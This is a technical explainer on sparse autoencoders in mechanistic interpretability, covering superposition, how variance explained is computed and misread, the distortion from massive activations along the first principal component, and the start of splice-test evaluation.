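# Coverage and Unexplained Error in Sparse-Autoencoder Decompositions

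## What a sparse autoencoder does and what coverage can mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as a language or a famous bridge. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its output, and builds on sparse coding, which neuroscientists and signal engineers developed in the 1990s. The sum never fully reproduces the original activity, so researchers report the percentage it accounts for. This is only one of several quantities that "coverage" can mean, but readers often take it as the share of the model that the SAE explains.

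### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which its layers revise one after another. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each activation has 2,304 numbers.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the layers share a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out normalisation, as

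$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the attention step, which moves information between tokens, and $h'_\ell$ is the residual stream after attention has added its output. $\mathrm{MLP}$ (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Applied layer by layer, the equation shows that the residual stream at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. One reason so many SAEs are trained on the residual stream is that a single vector can contain the summed outputs of half the model or more.

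### Superposition

Reading that vector entry by entry reveals little. No operation in the residual stream favors one axis over another, and even inside the MLP, where the axes (the "neurons") have a special role, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed an explanation called the superposition hypothesis. On this view, a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, and the overlap between directions causes little interference because only a few features are active at once.

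A feature here is a property that the model itself represents. This definition is loose. Elhage and colleagues considered three candidates and tentatively chose a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to causally affect the model's behaviour with respect to the concept it represents.

In the small experiment behind the hypothesis, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. With dense features, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, where each feature is absent four times in five, it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Fitting in more features than dimensions causes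 interference, so when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too.

Cosine similarity measures how far two directions overlap:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, whatever their lengths. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles to one another. If we allow cosines between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the number rises to $e^{\Omega(\varepsilon^2 n)}$, which grows exponentially with the dimension, according to the primer *Math for AI safety* (2026). So a model with a few thousand dimensions has room for millions of features.

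Having the space is only half of it, since someone also has to get the features back out. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the difficulty with colours. Let red, green and blue be three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = (-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}), \qquad d_3 = (-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$$

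A dark red (one third red, no green or blue) and a salmon pink (full red, two thirds each of green and blue) both land on the point (1/3, 0), so the point alone doesn't determine which colour went in. Allowing at most two of the three primaries to be active makes the decomposition unique, but it excludes salmon and white. This restriction is a form of sparsity, which an SAE also assumes.

Barez and colleagues point out that superposition is still an unproven assumption about large language models, that neurons can respond to several things for other reasons, and that some representations are not single directions.

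### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, for an activation $x$ with $n$ entries,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder on the left produces $M$ numbers, one for each latent, where $M$ is usually many times $n$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder on the right takes each latent that is still active, multiplies its value by that latent's decoder direction (a column of $W_{dec}$), and adds the results to a constant vector. What comes out is the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average over many tokens:

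$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second term, $S$ grows as more latents are active or as their values rise, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to $S$. Reducing one term tends to increase the other, because more active latents nearly always allow a better reconstruction.

McDougall and colleagues call a unit of the SAE a "latent" to distinguish it from a "feature". The distinction matters because a latent is a product of SAE training, and the claim that it matches a feature in the language model needs separate evidence. Much of the literature, including the Anthropic work below, uses "feature" for both.

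The colour directions define a complete SAE with three latents in two dimensions. The decoder directions are $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, the encoder uses the same vectors as weights, the constants are zero, and $\sigma$ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. For pure red, $x = (1, 0)$, the encoder computes 1, −½ and −½. ReLU turns these into (1, 0, 0), and the reconstruction is exact.

Now let red and green both be active at strength 1, so that $x = (0.5, 0.87)$. The encoder computes ½, ½ and −1, ReLU leaves (½, ½, 0), and the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43). The right two latents are on, but at half strength, because red and green have a cosine of −0.5 and each cancels half of the other's signal. The error has a quarter of the vector's squared length. Doubling the encoder weights would fix this case, but red would then come out at 2 in the first case. No ReLU encoder gives the right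 values for all three single colours and all three pairs, so some error remains even when the dictionary is perfect.

Two numbers describe the size of such a decomposition. Dictionary size is the number of latents, here three. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, here 1.5 over the two inputs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained much larger SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Dictionary size can overstate how many latents are in use, since about 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

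Researchers also compare dictionaries by measuring the cosine similarity between a decoder direction in one SAE and its nearest counterpart in another. They often count 0.7 or more as a match, which is far above what chance would produce. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.02 in absolute value, and the best match among about 70,000 random directions reaches only about 0.1. Still, two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, and one unit vector accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. This comparison doesn't involve the encoder, so two latents can match and still activate on different tokens.

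### How SAEs enforce sparsity

SAEs differ mainly in the choice of $\sigma$ and $S$. Four designs account for most of those in use.

- ReLU with an L1 penalty, the original recipe, adds up the values of the active latents and makes that sum the penalty, so training pushes weak latents to zero. It also shrinks the latents that ought to be on, which harms the reconstruction.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest latent values on each token and zeroes the rest, so L0 is fixed in advance and no penalty is necessary. Every token gets the same allowance, however simple or complicated it is.
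- BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, pools a batch of $n$ tokens and keeps the $n \times k$ largest values in the pool, so that some tokens end up with one active latent and others with more than 80. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the pool, since a token's decomposition should not depend on its neighbours in the batch.
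- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent its own learned threshold, passing values above it unchanged and zeroing those below, while the loss penalises L0 itself and so avoids the shrinkage. The thresholds have no usable gradient and training has to approximate one, and in the original form hitting a chosen L0 takes repeated runs with different values of $\lambda$.

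### Released suites

Most people who work with SAEs download a suite instead of training their own, because training a full set for one model is expensive. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides JumpReLU SAEs for all layers of two Gemma 2 models and selected layers of a third. Its successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. It has SAEs at three sites per layer (attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream), with dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to a million latents and target L0 values from 10 to 150. The team intended it for work on practical problems such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and written reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team wrote that it had deprioritised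 fundamental research on tools like SAEs, so the release is better seen as a resource for other researchers than as a sign of the team's confidence in the method.

The other large recent suite is Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026). It contains TopK SAEs for the residual stream at every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with $k$ at 50 or 100 and between 32,000 and 128,000 latents. The team used the SAEs more for model development than for explanation. When a model drifted into Chinese while answering an English prompt, they suppressed a strongly active latent associated with Chinese text, and the answer stayed in English. They also compared benchmarks by the latents each activates, classified toxic text, and built training signals to discourage endless repetition. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained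 a separate suite on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and used it to steer them towards refusing requests.

Researchers now also test the suites themselves. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports unexplained variance for 44 released SAEs and another six from Qwen-Scope.

### Four meanings of coverage

Most people who quote a coverage figure mean variance explained, which compares the squared reconstruction error with the spread of the activations around their mean. The 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet is a number of this kind. Variance explained takes little compute and requires no knowledge of what the model does with its activations. Leaving out that knowledge is also a weakness, because an error in a direction the model doesn't use counts as much as an equally large error in a direction the model depends on.

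Coverage can also mean how much of the model's behaviour is preserved when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Researchers measure this by making the replacement during a run and recording the increase in next-token prediction loss. Explaining more variance doesn't always make this increase smaller. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann et al. found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every sparsity level they tried, but preserved the model's predictions better only at the sparsest level. When He et al. doubled the target L0 on Qwen3-1.7B from 80 to 160, variance explained changed little, but the increase in loss generally became smaller.

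A more ambitious meaning of coverage is the share of the model's features that the dictionary contains. An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly and still miss features. If we replace the three latents in the colour example with four that point along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the SAE rebuilds every point in the plane exactly with at most two latents active, so variance explained is 100% and the splice cost is zero. But only red has its own latent. Green and blue are each represented as a mixture of two latents, so inspecting the dictionary would not reveal them. The original SAE has a latent for every colour, but its reconstruction misses a quarter of the squared length whenever two colours of equal strength occur together.

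Trained SAEs can also explain most of the variance while recovering few of the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained four SAE designs on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features. In its more realistic setting, where some features are far more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. The experimenters could calculate this share only because they had chosen the features themselves. Nobody has a full list of the features in a real language model, so the share an SAE recovers there can't be calculated.

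Finally, coverage may refer to how much of the computation from prompt to answer an explanation traces. Researchers describe this computation as a circuit, a graph of components or latents with arrows showing how they influence one another. They usually build it from transcoders, relatives of SAEs that rebuild an MLP's output from its input. McDougall and colleagues took one prompt and plotted how many latents a graph needs to reach a given fraction of its total influence on the prediction. That fraction is relative to the graph's own total for that prompt, and Barez and colleagues warn that circuits may capture only a subset of what the model computes. A residual-stream SAE could rebuild every activation at its layer without error and still trace none of the computation, because it shows what the activation vector contains but not which components produced it or how later layers use it.

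## Computing variance explained and reading the number

Variance explained takes only a few lines of code to compute, but two careful teams can get very different values for the same layer. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan trained SAEs on layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B that explained 99.2% of the variance with 64 latents active per token. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) trained an SAE on the same layer, also with 64 active latents but with a dictionary eight times as large, and it explained 58.0%. Much of this gap comes from a few tokens with enormous activations, which Delisle and Tan left at full size and Chaudhry and colleagues scaled down.

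### The calculation, step by step

Computing variance explained starts with choosing a layer and a sample of text. The result can vary by layer even within one suite of SAEs. When Delisle and Tan evaluated Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents and about 40 active, the unexplained share was 22.6% at layer 6, 24.5% at layer 12 and 29.0% at layer 22. The text should be new to the SAE, since an SAE may fit its training text better than other text. Delisle and Tan trained their own SAEs on five million activations from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and evaluated them on 200,000 tokens from the test split. They cut each passage to 128 tokens and dropped the padding added to short passages.

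Next, the model runs over the text. Each token $t$ gives an activation $x_t$, which goes through the SAE and comes out as a reconstruction $\hat{x}_t$. Averaging all the activations gives the mean $\bar{x}$. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is then

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

and variance explained is one minus this. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than a constant guess at the mean. Values above 1 are possible, and they make variance explained negative. For readers who know regression, this is $1 - R^2$ with squared lengths in place of squared numbers.

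Subtracting the mean in the denominator is easy to forget. The mean is the same for every token, and the SAE can supply it through the decoder's constant vector without activating any latents, so reconstructing it should not count toward variance explained. Without the subtraction, the denominator is the average squared length of the activations, which equals the variance plus the squared length of the mean. Suppose the variance is 100, the average squared error is 20 and the squared length of the mean is 900. The correct figure is 80%, but skipping the subtraction gives 98%. Delisle and Tan subtract the mean of the training activations instead of the mean of the test activations. This increases the denominator by the squared distance between the two means, so the effect is small if the training and test texts are similar.

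### Two formulas under one name

The formula above divides one average by another, since the number of tokens cancels. A second formula also goes by the name of FVU. It computes a ratio for each token and then averages the ratios:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_A = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{FVU}_B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \frac{\|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}{\|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

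In a hypothetical sample of four tokens, three have a squared distance of 100 from the mean and a squared error of 20. The fourth is an outlier with a squared distance of 10,000 and a squared error of 50.

| | Squared distance from the mean | Squared error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three ordinary tokens | 100 | 20 | 0.200 |
| Outlier | 10,000 | 50 | 0.005 |
| All four together | 10,300 | 110 | 0.011 |

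The first formula gives 110/10,300, or 1.1% unexplained, so the SAE explains 98.9% of the variance. The second averages 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.005 to get 15.1% unexplained, so the SAE explains 84.9%. The outlier accounts for 97% of the total squared distance, so it largely determines the first figure, but it gets only a quarter of the weight in the second.

The second formula has a worse defect, though it may seem fairer. If we add a fifth token close to the mean, with a squared distance of 1 and the usual squared error of 20, its ratio is 20. The first formula's result barely changes, to 98.7%, but the second now gives an FVU of 4.12, or minus 312% explained. The second result is also no longer a fraction of any variance, which is why some researchers regard the second formula as a bug and not as an alternative definition.

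The second formula has nevertheless been widely used. SAELens and SAEBench, two open-source packages for training and testing SAEs, have both used it, as has Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents, for its figures. On Pythia-70M, a small open research model, the two versions were roughly proportional across a set of SAEs for one layer, but the ratio differed between layers 3 and 4. Either formula is probably adequate for ranking SAEs for one layer, as long as the same one is used for every SAE.

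A third version computes an FVU for each coordinate of the activation and averages them. Its value depends on the choice of axes, and a coordinate that hardly varies counts as much as one that holds most of the variance. From here on, FVU means the first formula.

### Tokens, normalisation and L0

Variance explained can vary widely for the same SAE, even with the same formula. Delisle and Tan took a released SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active, and changed only the length of the text passages and which tokens they counted.

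| Passage length | Tokens counted | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 97.6% |
| 128 | All but the first position | 96.0% |
| 512 | All | 93.7% |
| 512 | All but the first position | 91.4% |
| 2,049 | All | 88.1% |
| 2,049 | All but the separators between documents | 87.8% |

Variance explained falls by almost ten points when the same SAE is evaluated on longer passages. This is likely because very large activations occur mostly near the start of a passage. The start makes up a larger share of the tokens in short passages, so reconstructing those activations raises variance explained more.

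Normalisation has a similar effect. Many teams rescale each activation to a fixed length before training, so that one set of hyperparameters works across models and layers. In the four-token example, rescaling the outlier's distance from the mean to match the others shrinks its squared distance to 100 and its squared error to 0.5. The first formula then gives 60.5/400, or 15.1% unexplained, the same as the second formula gave before rescaling. The two formulas agree whenever every token is equally far from the mean. Chaudhry and colleagues rescale each activation to length $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is its number of entries. They measure that length from zero rather than the mean, so the formulas agree only approximately, but an outlier still loses most of its extra weight.

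Variance explained changes more predictably with L0. Chaudhry and colleagues trained TopK SAEs that differed only in the number of active latents. On Pythia-70M, variance explained was 68.0% at an L0 of 16, 76.0% at 32 and 90.4% at 128. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 50.5% at 32, 58.0% at 64 and 65.6% at 128. These increases don't mean that the SAEs with larger L0 found better directions, because they could also use more numbers to describe each activation. A Pythia-70M activation has 512 entries, so an L0 of 128 allows a quarter as many numbers as the activation has. At an L0 of 512, latents that point along the axes would reconstruct every activation completely, as in the colour example.

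Comparing methods at different L0 values can favour the wrong one. Chaudhry and colleagues propose the adaptive elastic net SAE, which adjusts the penalty on each latent so that fewer latents permanently stop activating. On Pythia-70M at an L0 of 128, it explained 85.4% of the variance, while TopK explained 90.4% at the same L0. Comparing it with TopK at an L0 of 32, where TopK explained 76.0%, would wrongly suggest that the new design reconstructs better. Its advantage was that it left 3% of its latents unused, against 12% for TopK. A fair comparison fixes L0 or, better, plots variance explained against L0 for each method.

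Measuring L0 on the evaluation tokens is also worthwhile, because it may differ from the L0 on a released SAE's label. One Gemma Scope SAE with a labelled L0 of 100 averaged 114 active latents on Delisle and Tan's text.

### PCA and K-means as baselines

Whether 80% is a lot depends on what a simpler method would get. The standard method for this comparison is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, called the first principal component (PC1), then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The first $k$ components give the best reconstruction possible from any fixed set of $k$ directions. An SAE with an L0 of $k$ also uses $k$ numbers per token, but it can use different directions for different tokens.

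Delisle and Tan compared the two with 64 coefficients each. They also tried an adaptive PCA, which keeps each token's 64 largest coefficients, whichever components they belong to. Because PC1 dominates these models so heavily, Delisle and Tan measured only the variance outside it. The table gives the percentage of that variance each method left unexplained.

| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | TopK SAE |
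|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 33.6 | 21.1 | 11.6 |
| GPT-2 | 54.5 | 36.2 | 14.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52.3 | 42.6 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3 | 58.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.5 | 47.2 | 31.6 |

The SAE explains more variance than either form of PCA in every comparison. On GPT-2, slightly less than half of its 40-point lead over fixed PCA comes from choosing directions separately for each token, which adaptive PCA also does. The rest comes from having more directions to choose from (3,072 latents against 767 remaining components) and from learning directions that need not be orthogonal. The budgets match in number of coefficients, but specifying which 64 of 3,072 latents are active takes more information than specifying which 64 of 767 components are. The comparison is good evidence that the activations suit a sparse description with a large dictionary, but weaker evidence that individual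 directions match features. An SAE with some of its parts frozen at random values is a stricter baseline for the second claim.

K-means clustering, a cruder baseline, sorts the activations into a fixed number of groups and replaces each activation with its group's average, so it behaves roughly like an SAE with one active latent per token. On layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, K-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters explained 72–87% of the variance. Basic SAEs did about as well, and better ones often exceeded 90%. In an attempt to repeat the test on GPT-2, K-means with 3,072 clusters explained about 87%, while an SAE with 32 active latents explained about 95%.

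The first version of the Pythia-70M comparison, which circulated online, was much less favorable to SAEs. In it, K-means explained up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with more than 100 active latents matched. The K-means values were computed with the first formula, while the SAE values, taken from Neuronpedia, used the second. Using one formula for every point lowered the K-means range to 72–87%. The original code also omitted the mean subtraction, but correcting that changed little.

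The corrected comparison makes a figure of 80% less impressive, but it supports neither enthusiasm for SAEs nor dismissal of them. A method that stores a few thousand typical activations and looks up the nearest one can reach 80% without breaking any activation into parts. Outliers make this even easier. In the four-token example, a method that stores the outlier and predicts the mean for everything else leaves only 300 of the 10,300 unexplained. It therefore explains 97.1% of the variance, even though it gives no information about the other three tokens.

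### Massive activations

Real language models contain outliers of this kind, called massive activations. These are unusually large values in a few entries of the activation at a few token positions, often the first. Early MLP layers write them into the residual stream, and the values depend little on what the text is about. Massive activations are connected with attention sinks. At each token, an attention head's weights over the available tokens must sum to 1, and a sink is a token that receives the weight when nothing else is relevant.

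The large values always fall in the same few entries, so they stretch the cloud of activations along one direction, which becomes PC1. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan examined, PC1 accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. This effect comes from training. In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounts for about 5% of the variance where tokens enter the model, 59% after layer 2, 93% after layer 3 and 45% after layer 10. In copies of the model with random weights, it stays near 4–5% at every layer.

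Dropping the first position solves the problem for only some models. The table shows PC1's share of the variance in passages of up to 128 tokens, with PC1 recomputed for each selection. Special tokens are markers that the tokenizer adds, such as the one that opens a text.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
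| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary tokens further along in the text also have massive activations, so the analyst can't remove them by position.

PC1 affects the models' predictions, so it can't be discarded as measurement error. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's coefficient on PC1 with the overall average, the prediction loss of Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.58 to 8.44. Doing the same to random directions left the loss at about 2.59. In Llama-3.1-8B the loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61, but it stayed at 2.60 when they used the average for each token position instead. Llama's predictions therefore depend on the coefficient, but the coefficient depends almost entirely on the token's position. An SAE that reproduces it explains nearly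 all of the variance while capturing very little about the text.

### Splitting the error along PC1

The size of this effect follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Let $e_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t$ be the reconstruction error on a token. Split it into a part along PC1, $e_t^{\parallel}$, and a part at right angles to PC1, $e_t^{\perp}$. The squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. The same holds for the distance from the mean, so the total squared distance $T$ splits into $T_\parallel$ and $T_\perp$. Dividing the summed squared error by $T$ gives

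$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{T_\parallel}{T}\cdot\frac{\sum_t \|e_t^{\parallel}\|^2}{T_\parallel} + \frac{T_\perp}{T}\cdot\frac{\sum_t \|e_t^{\perp}\|^2}{T_\perp}$$

The fraction $T_\parallel / T$ is PC1's share of the variance, which Delisle and Tan write as $w_1$. The other fractions are the FVU along PC1 and the FVU of everything else, which they call content FVU:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{total} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{PC1} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{content}$$

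So far this is exact. In the SAEs that they trained, error along PC1 makes up less than 0.3% of the total error, so the first term nearly vanishes and

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{content} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{total}}{1 - w_1}$$

The quantity $1/(1 - w_1)$ is the dominance factor. If PC1 has 90% of the variance, the content FVU is about ten times the total FVU. In the four-token example, suppose the outlier differs from the mean only along PC1, the other three tokens differ from the mean only in other directions, and all the error lies outside PC1. Then $w_1$ is 10,000/10,300 and the dominance factor is 34.3. The SAE that explained 98.9% of the total variance leaves 110/300, or 36.7%, of the content variance unexplained.

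Qwen-2.5-7B is the most extreme real case. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explain 99.96% of its total variance but leave 33.0% of its content variance unexplained, so their content FVU is about 890 times their total FVU. Total FVU can also rank models in the wrong order. The SAEs for Gemma 2 9B have a total FVU of 6.7%, 180 times that of the Qwen SAEs, but their content FVU is lower, at 21.7% against 33.0%.

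GPT-2 provides a check of the formula. Delisle and Tan list its $w_1$ as 0.970, which gives a dominance factor of 33.3. The total FVU on test tokens is 0.00443, so the content FVU should be about 0.148. The measured value is 0.141, about 5% lower, because PC1's share on the test tokens is 0.9685 rather than 0.970. Using 0.9685 gives a factor of 31.7 and a content FVU of 0.141, which matches the measured value. When $w_1$ is close to 1, small differences in it change the factor substantially, so it has to come from the same tokens as the FVU. For Qwen-2.5-7B, rounding $w_1$ from 0.99888 to 0.999 would change the factor from 893 to 1,000.

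Content FVU is much steadier than total FVU. For the Pythia-160M SAE whose variance explained ranged from 87.8% to 97.6% depending on the choice of tokens, content FVU stays between 17.8% and 20.3%. It also reveals differences that are hard to see in variance explained. On GPT-2, raising L0 from 32 to 128 increases variance explained only from 99.2% to 99.5%, but reduces content FVU from 18.3% to 11.3%. Content error and total error can even move in opposite directions. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that the principal components have roughly equal variance, cut the content error of the Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs by 39% but raised their total error by a factor of 2.4.

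Singling out PC1 is reasonable in Pythia-160M at layer 6 because no second direction dominates the remaining variance. PC1 has 92.4% of the total variance and the next component has 0.7%, or about 9% of what is left. But removing PC1 doesn't remove all the influence of the outlier tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the 1.9% of tokens with the largest activations still account for about a quarter of the content error, because the SAE uses nearly all of its active latents on those tokens to rebuild PC1. Different training runs use different latents for this, and training with PC1 bypassed avoids the problem.

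For layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, using content FVU narrows the gap between the two teams' results without closing it. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explain 74.5% of the content variance, while Chaudhry and colleagues report 58.0% of total variance explained on normalised activations. The remaining difference could have several causes. Chaudhry and colleagues used the Pile, which is much more varied than Wikipedia, and 80% of the latents in their SAE were never active, leaving about 26,000 of 131,072 in use.

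### Released suites and a vision model

The damage varies widely among the released suites. The table shows content FVU divided by total FVU for the language-model suites that Delisle and Tan tested on passages of up to 128 tokens. Llama Scope is a suite for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Suite | SAEs tested | Median ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | 6 | 1.02 | 1.02–1.06 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 2 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
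| Gemma Scope | 24 | 1.05 | 1.04–1.56 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 12 | 2.1 | 1.35–2.20 |
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | 6 | 98.8 | 4–220 |
| Qwen-Scope, extreme norms removed | 6 | about 1.03 | 1.03–1.09 |

Three of the suites look safe because of choices made before FVU was computed. Llama Scope and Gemma Scope leave out start, end and padding tokens. OpenAI's SAEs normalise each activation first, and for the same GPT-2 dictionary the ratio is 1.03 on the normalised scale and 10.9 on the original scale. The Gemma Scope median also obscures higher ratios in the middle layers, where much interpretability work takes place. At layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B the ratio is 1.56, and one SAE there explains 75.1% of all variance but only 61.4% of the content variance.

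Gemma Scope 2 leaves out the same special tokens and still has a median ratio of 2.1. One of its SAEs for layer 13 of Gemma 3 1B leaves 16.6% of all variance and 36.2% of content variance unexplained. All twelve SAEs tested are for Gemma 3 1B, one of the smallest of the five models the suite covers, so the ratio could differ for the larger models.

Qwen-Scope needs more care because the Qwen team removed activations with extreme norms (lengths) before training and didn't publish the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm, and at the early and middle layers all three removed the same 0.8% of tokens. At layer 18, an SAE with 50 active latents has a total FVU of 0.225 on all tokens and 0.329 on the filtered ones. Filtering therefore lowers variance explained from 77% to 67%, but it also lowers the content FVU from 20.8 to 0.337. A content FVU of 20.8 means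 that outside PC1 the SAE's squared error is about twenty times that of a constant guess. The shortcut $1/(1-w_1)$ is also unreliable here. On all tokens it gives a ratio of content FVU to total FVU of 111, but the measured ratio is 92, because about a sixth of the error lies along PC1. At layer 7 about half of it does. The exact split still holds, but the approximation requires an SAE that reconstructs PC1 well, and these SAEs were trained without extreme tokens.

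Delisle and Tan confirmed this explanation in a controlled experiment by training GPT-2 SAEs with the extreme-norm tokens removed from the training data. On ordinary tokens, these SAEs left 9.3% of the variance unexplained, compared with 9.4% for standard SAEs. On all tokens, their FVU was 3.5, or 350%. Filtering is reasonable for studying ordinary tokens, but the resulting SAE has no valid coverage figure for the excluded tokens.

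The same pattern appears outside language. DINOv2 is a vision transformer that learns from unlabeled images and represents each image as a grid of patches. Some background patches have very large activations, which the model appears to use to store intermediate results. In the base-size model, PC1 accounts for 96.2% of the variance across patches. SAEs trained on this model have a total FVU of 0.013 but a content FVU of 0.343, about 26 times as large. Another version of the model has registers, extra tokens that give it somewhere else to store these results. In that version, PC1 accounts for only 4% of the variance, and the total FVU of 0.428 is close to the content FVU of 0.441. Variance explained alone would therefore exaggerate how much harder the model with registers is to decompose, because it falls from 98.7% to 57.2% while content FVU rises by only about ten percentage points.

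### What to state beside the figure

A percentage without its conditions can't be compared with any other. For Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs, a usable statement would contain the following.

- **Model and layer:** GPT-2, output of block 6 (counting from zero).
- **Tokens:** 200,000 from the WikiText-103 test split, in passages of up to 128 tokens. The first position counts, padding doesn't, and no token is left out for its norm.
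- **Scale:** original activations, with the mean of the training activations subtracted.
- **SAE:** TopK with 3,072 latents and a measured L0 of 64, averaged over five training runs.
- **Formula:** ratio of averages.
- **Result:** total FVU 0.0044, $w_1$ 0.9685, content FVU 0.141.
- **Baseline:** with 64 coefficients, PCA leaves 0.545 of the content variance unexplained (0.362 if it may choose components per token), measured on a separate sample of training activations.

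If a paper reports only the total variance explained, a reader with access to the model can measure $w_1$ on the same tokens and estimate the content FVU without running the SAE, provided that the SAE reconstructs PC1 well. The reader can't make this estimate if the paper doesn't specify which tokens were excluded or whether the activations were normalised, because the same SAE could have produced anything from a modest figure to one above 99% depending on those choices.

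## Testing whether the reconstruction preserves what the model does

Content FVU corrects for PC1, but it still weighs an error by its size rather than its effect on the model. To measure that effect, researchers put the reconstruction back into the model and compare the model's predictions with the original ones.

### The splice test

In a splice test, the model runs normally up to the SAE's layer. The experimenter then replaces each token's activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it, runs the remaining layers on the reconstructions, and compares the result with an unmodified run on the same text.

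The usual measure is the next-token prediction loss. For one token this is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Averaging over many tokens gives a loss in units called nats. The splice cost is the increase:

$$\text{splice cost} = L_{spliced} - L_{original}$$

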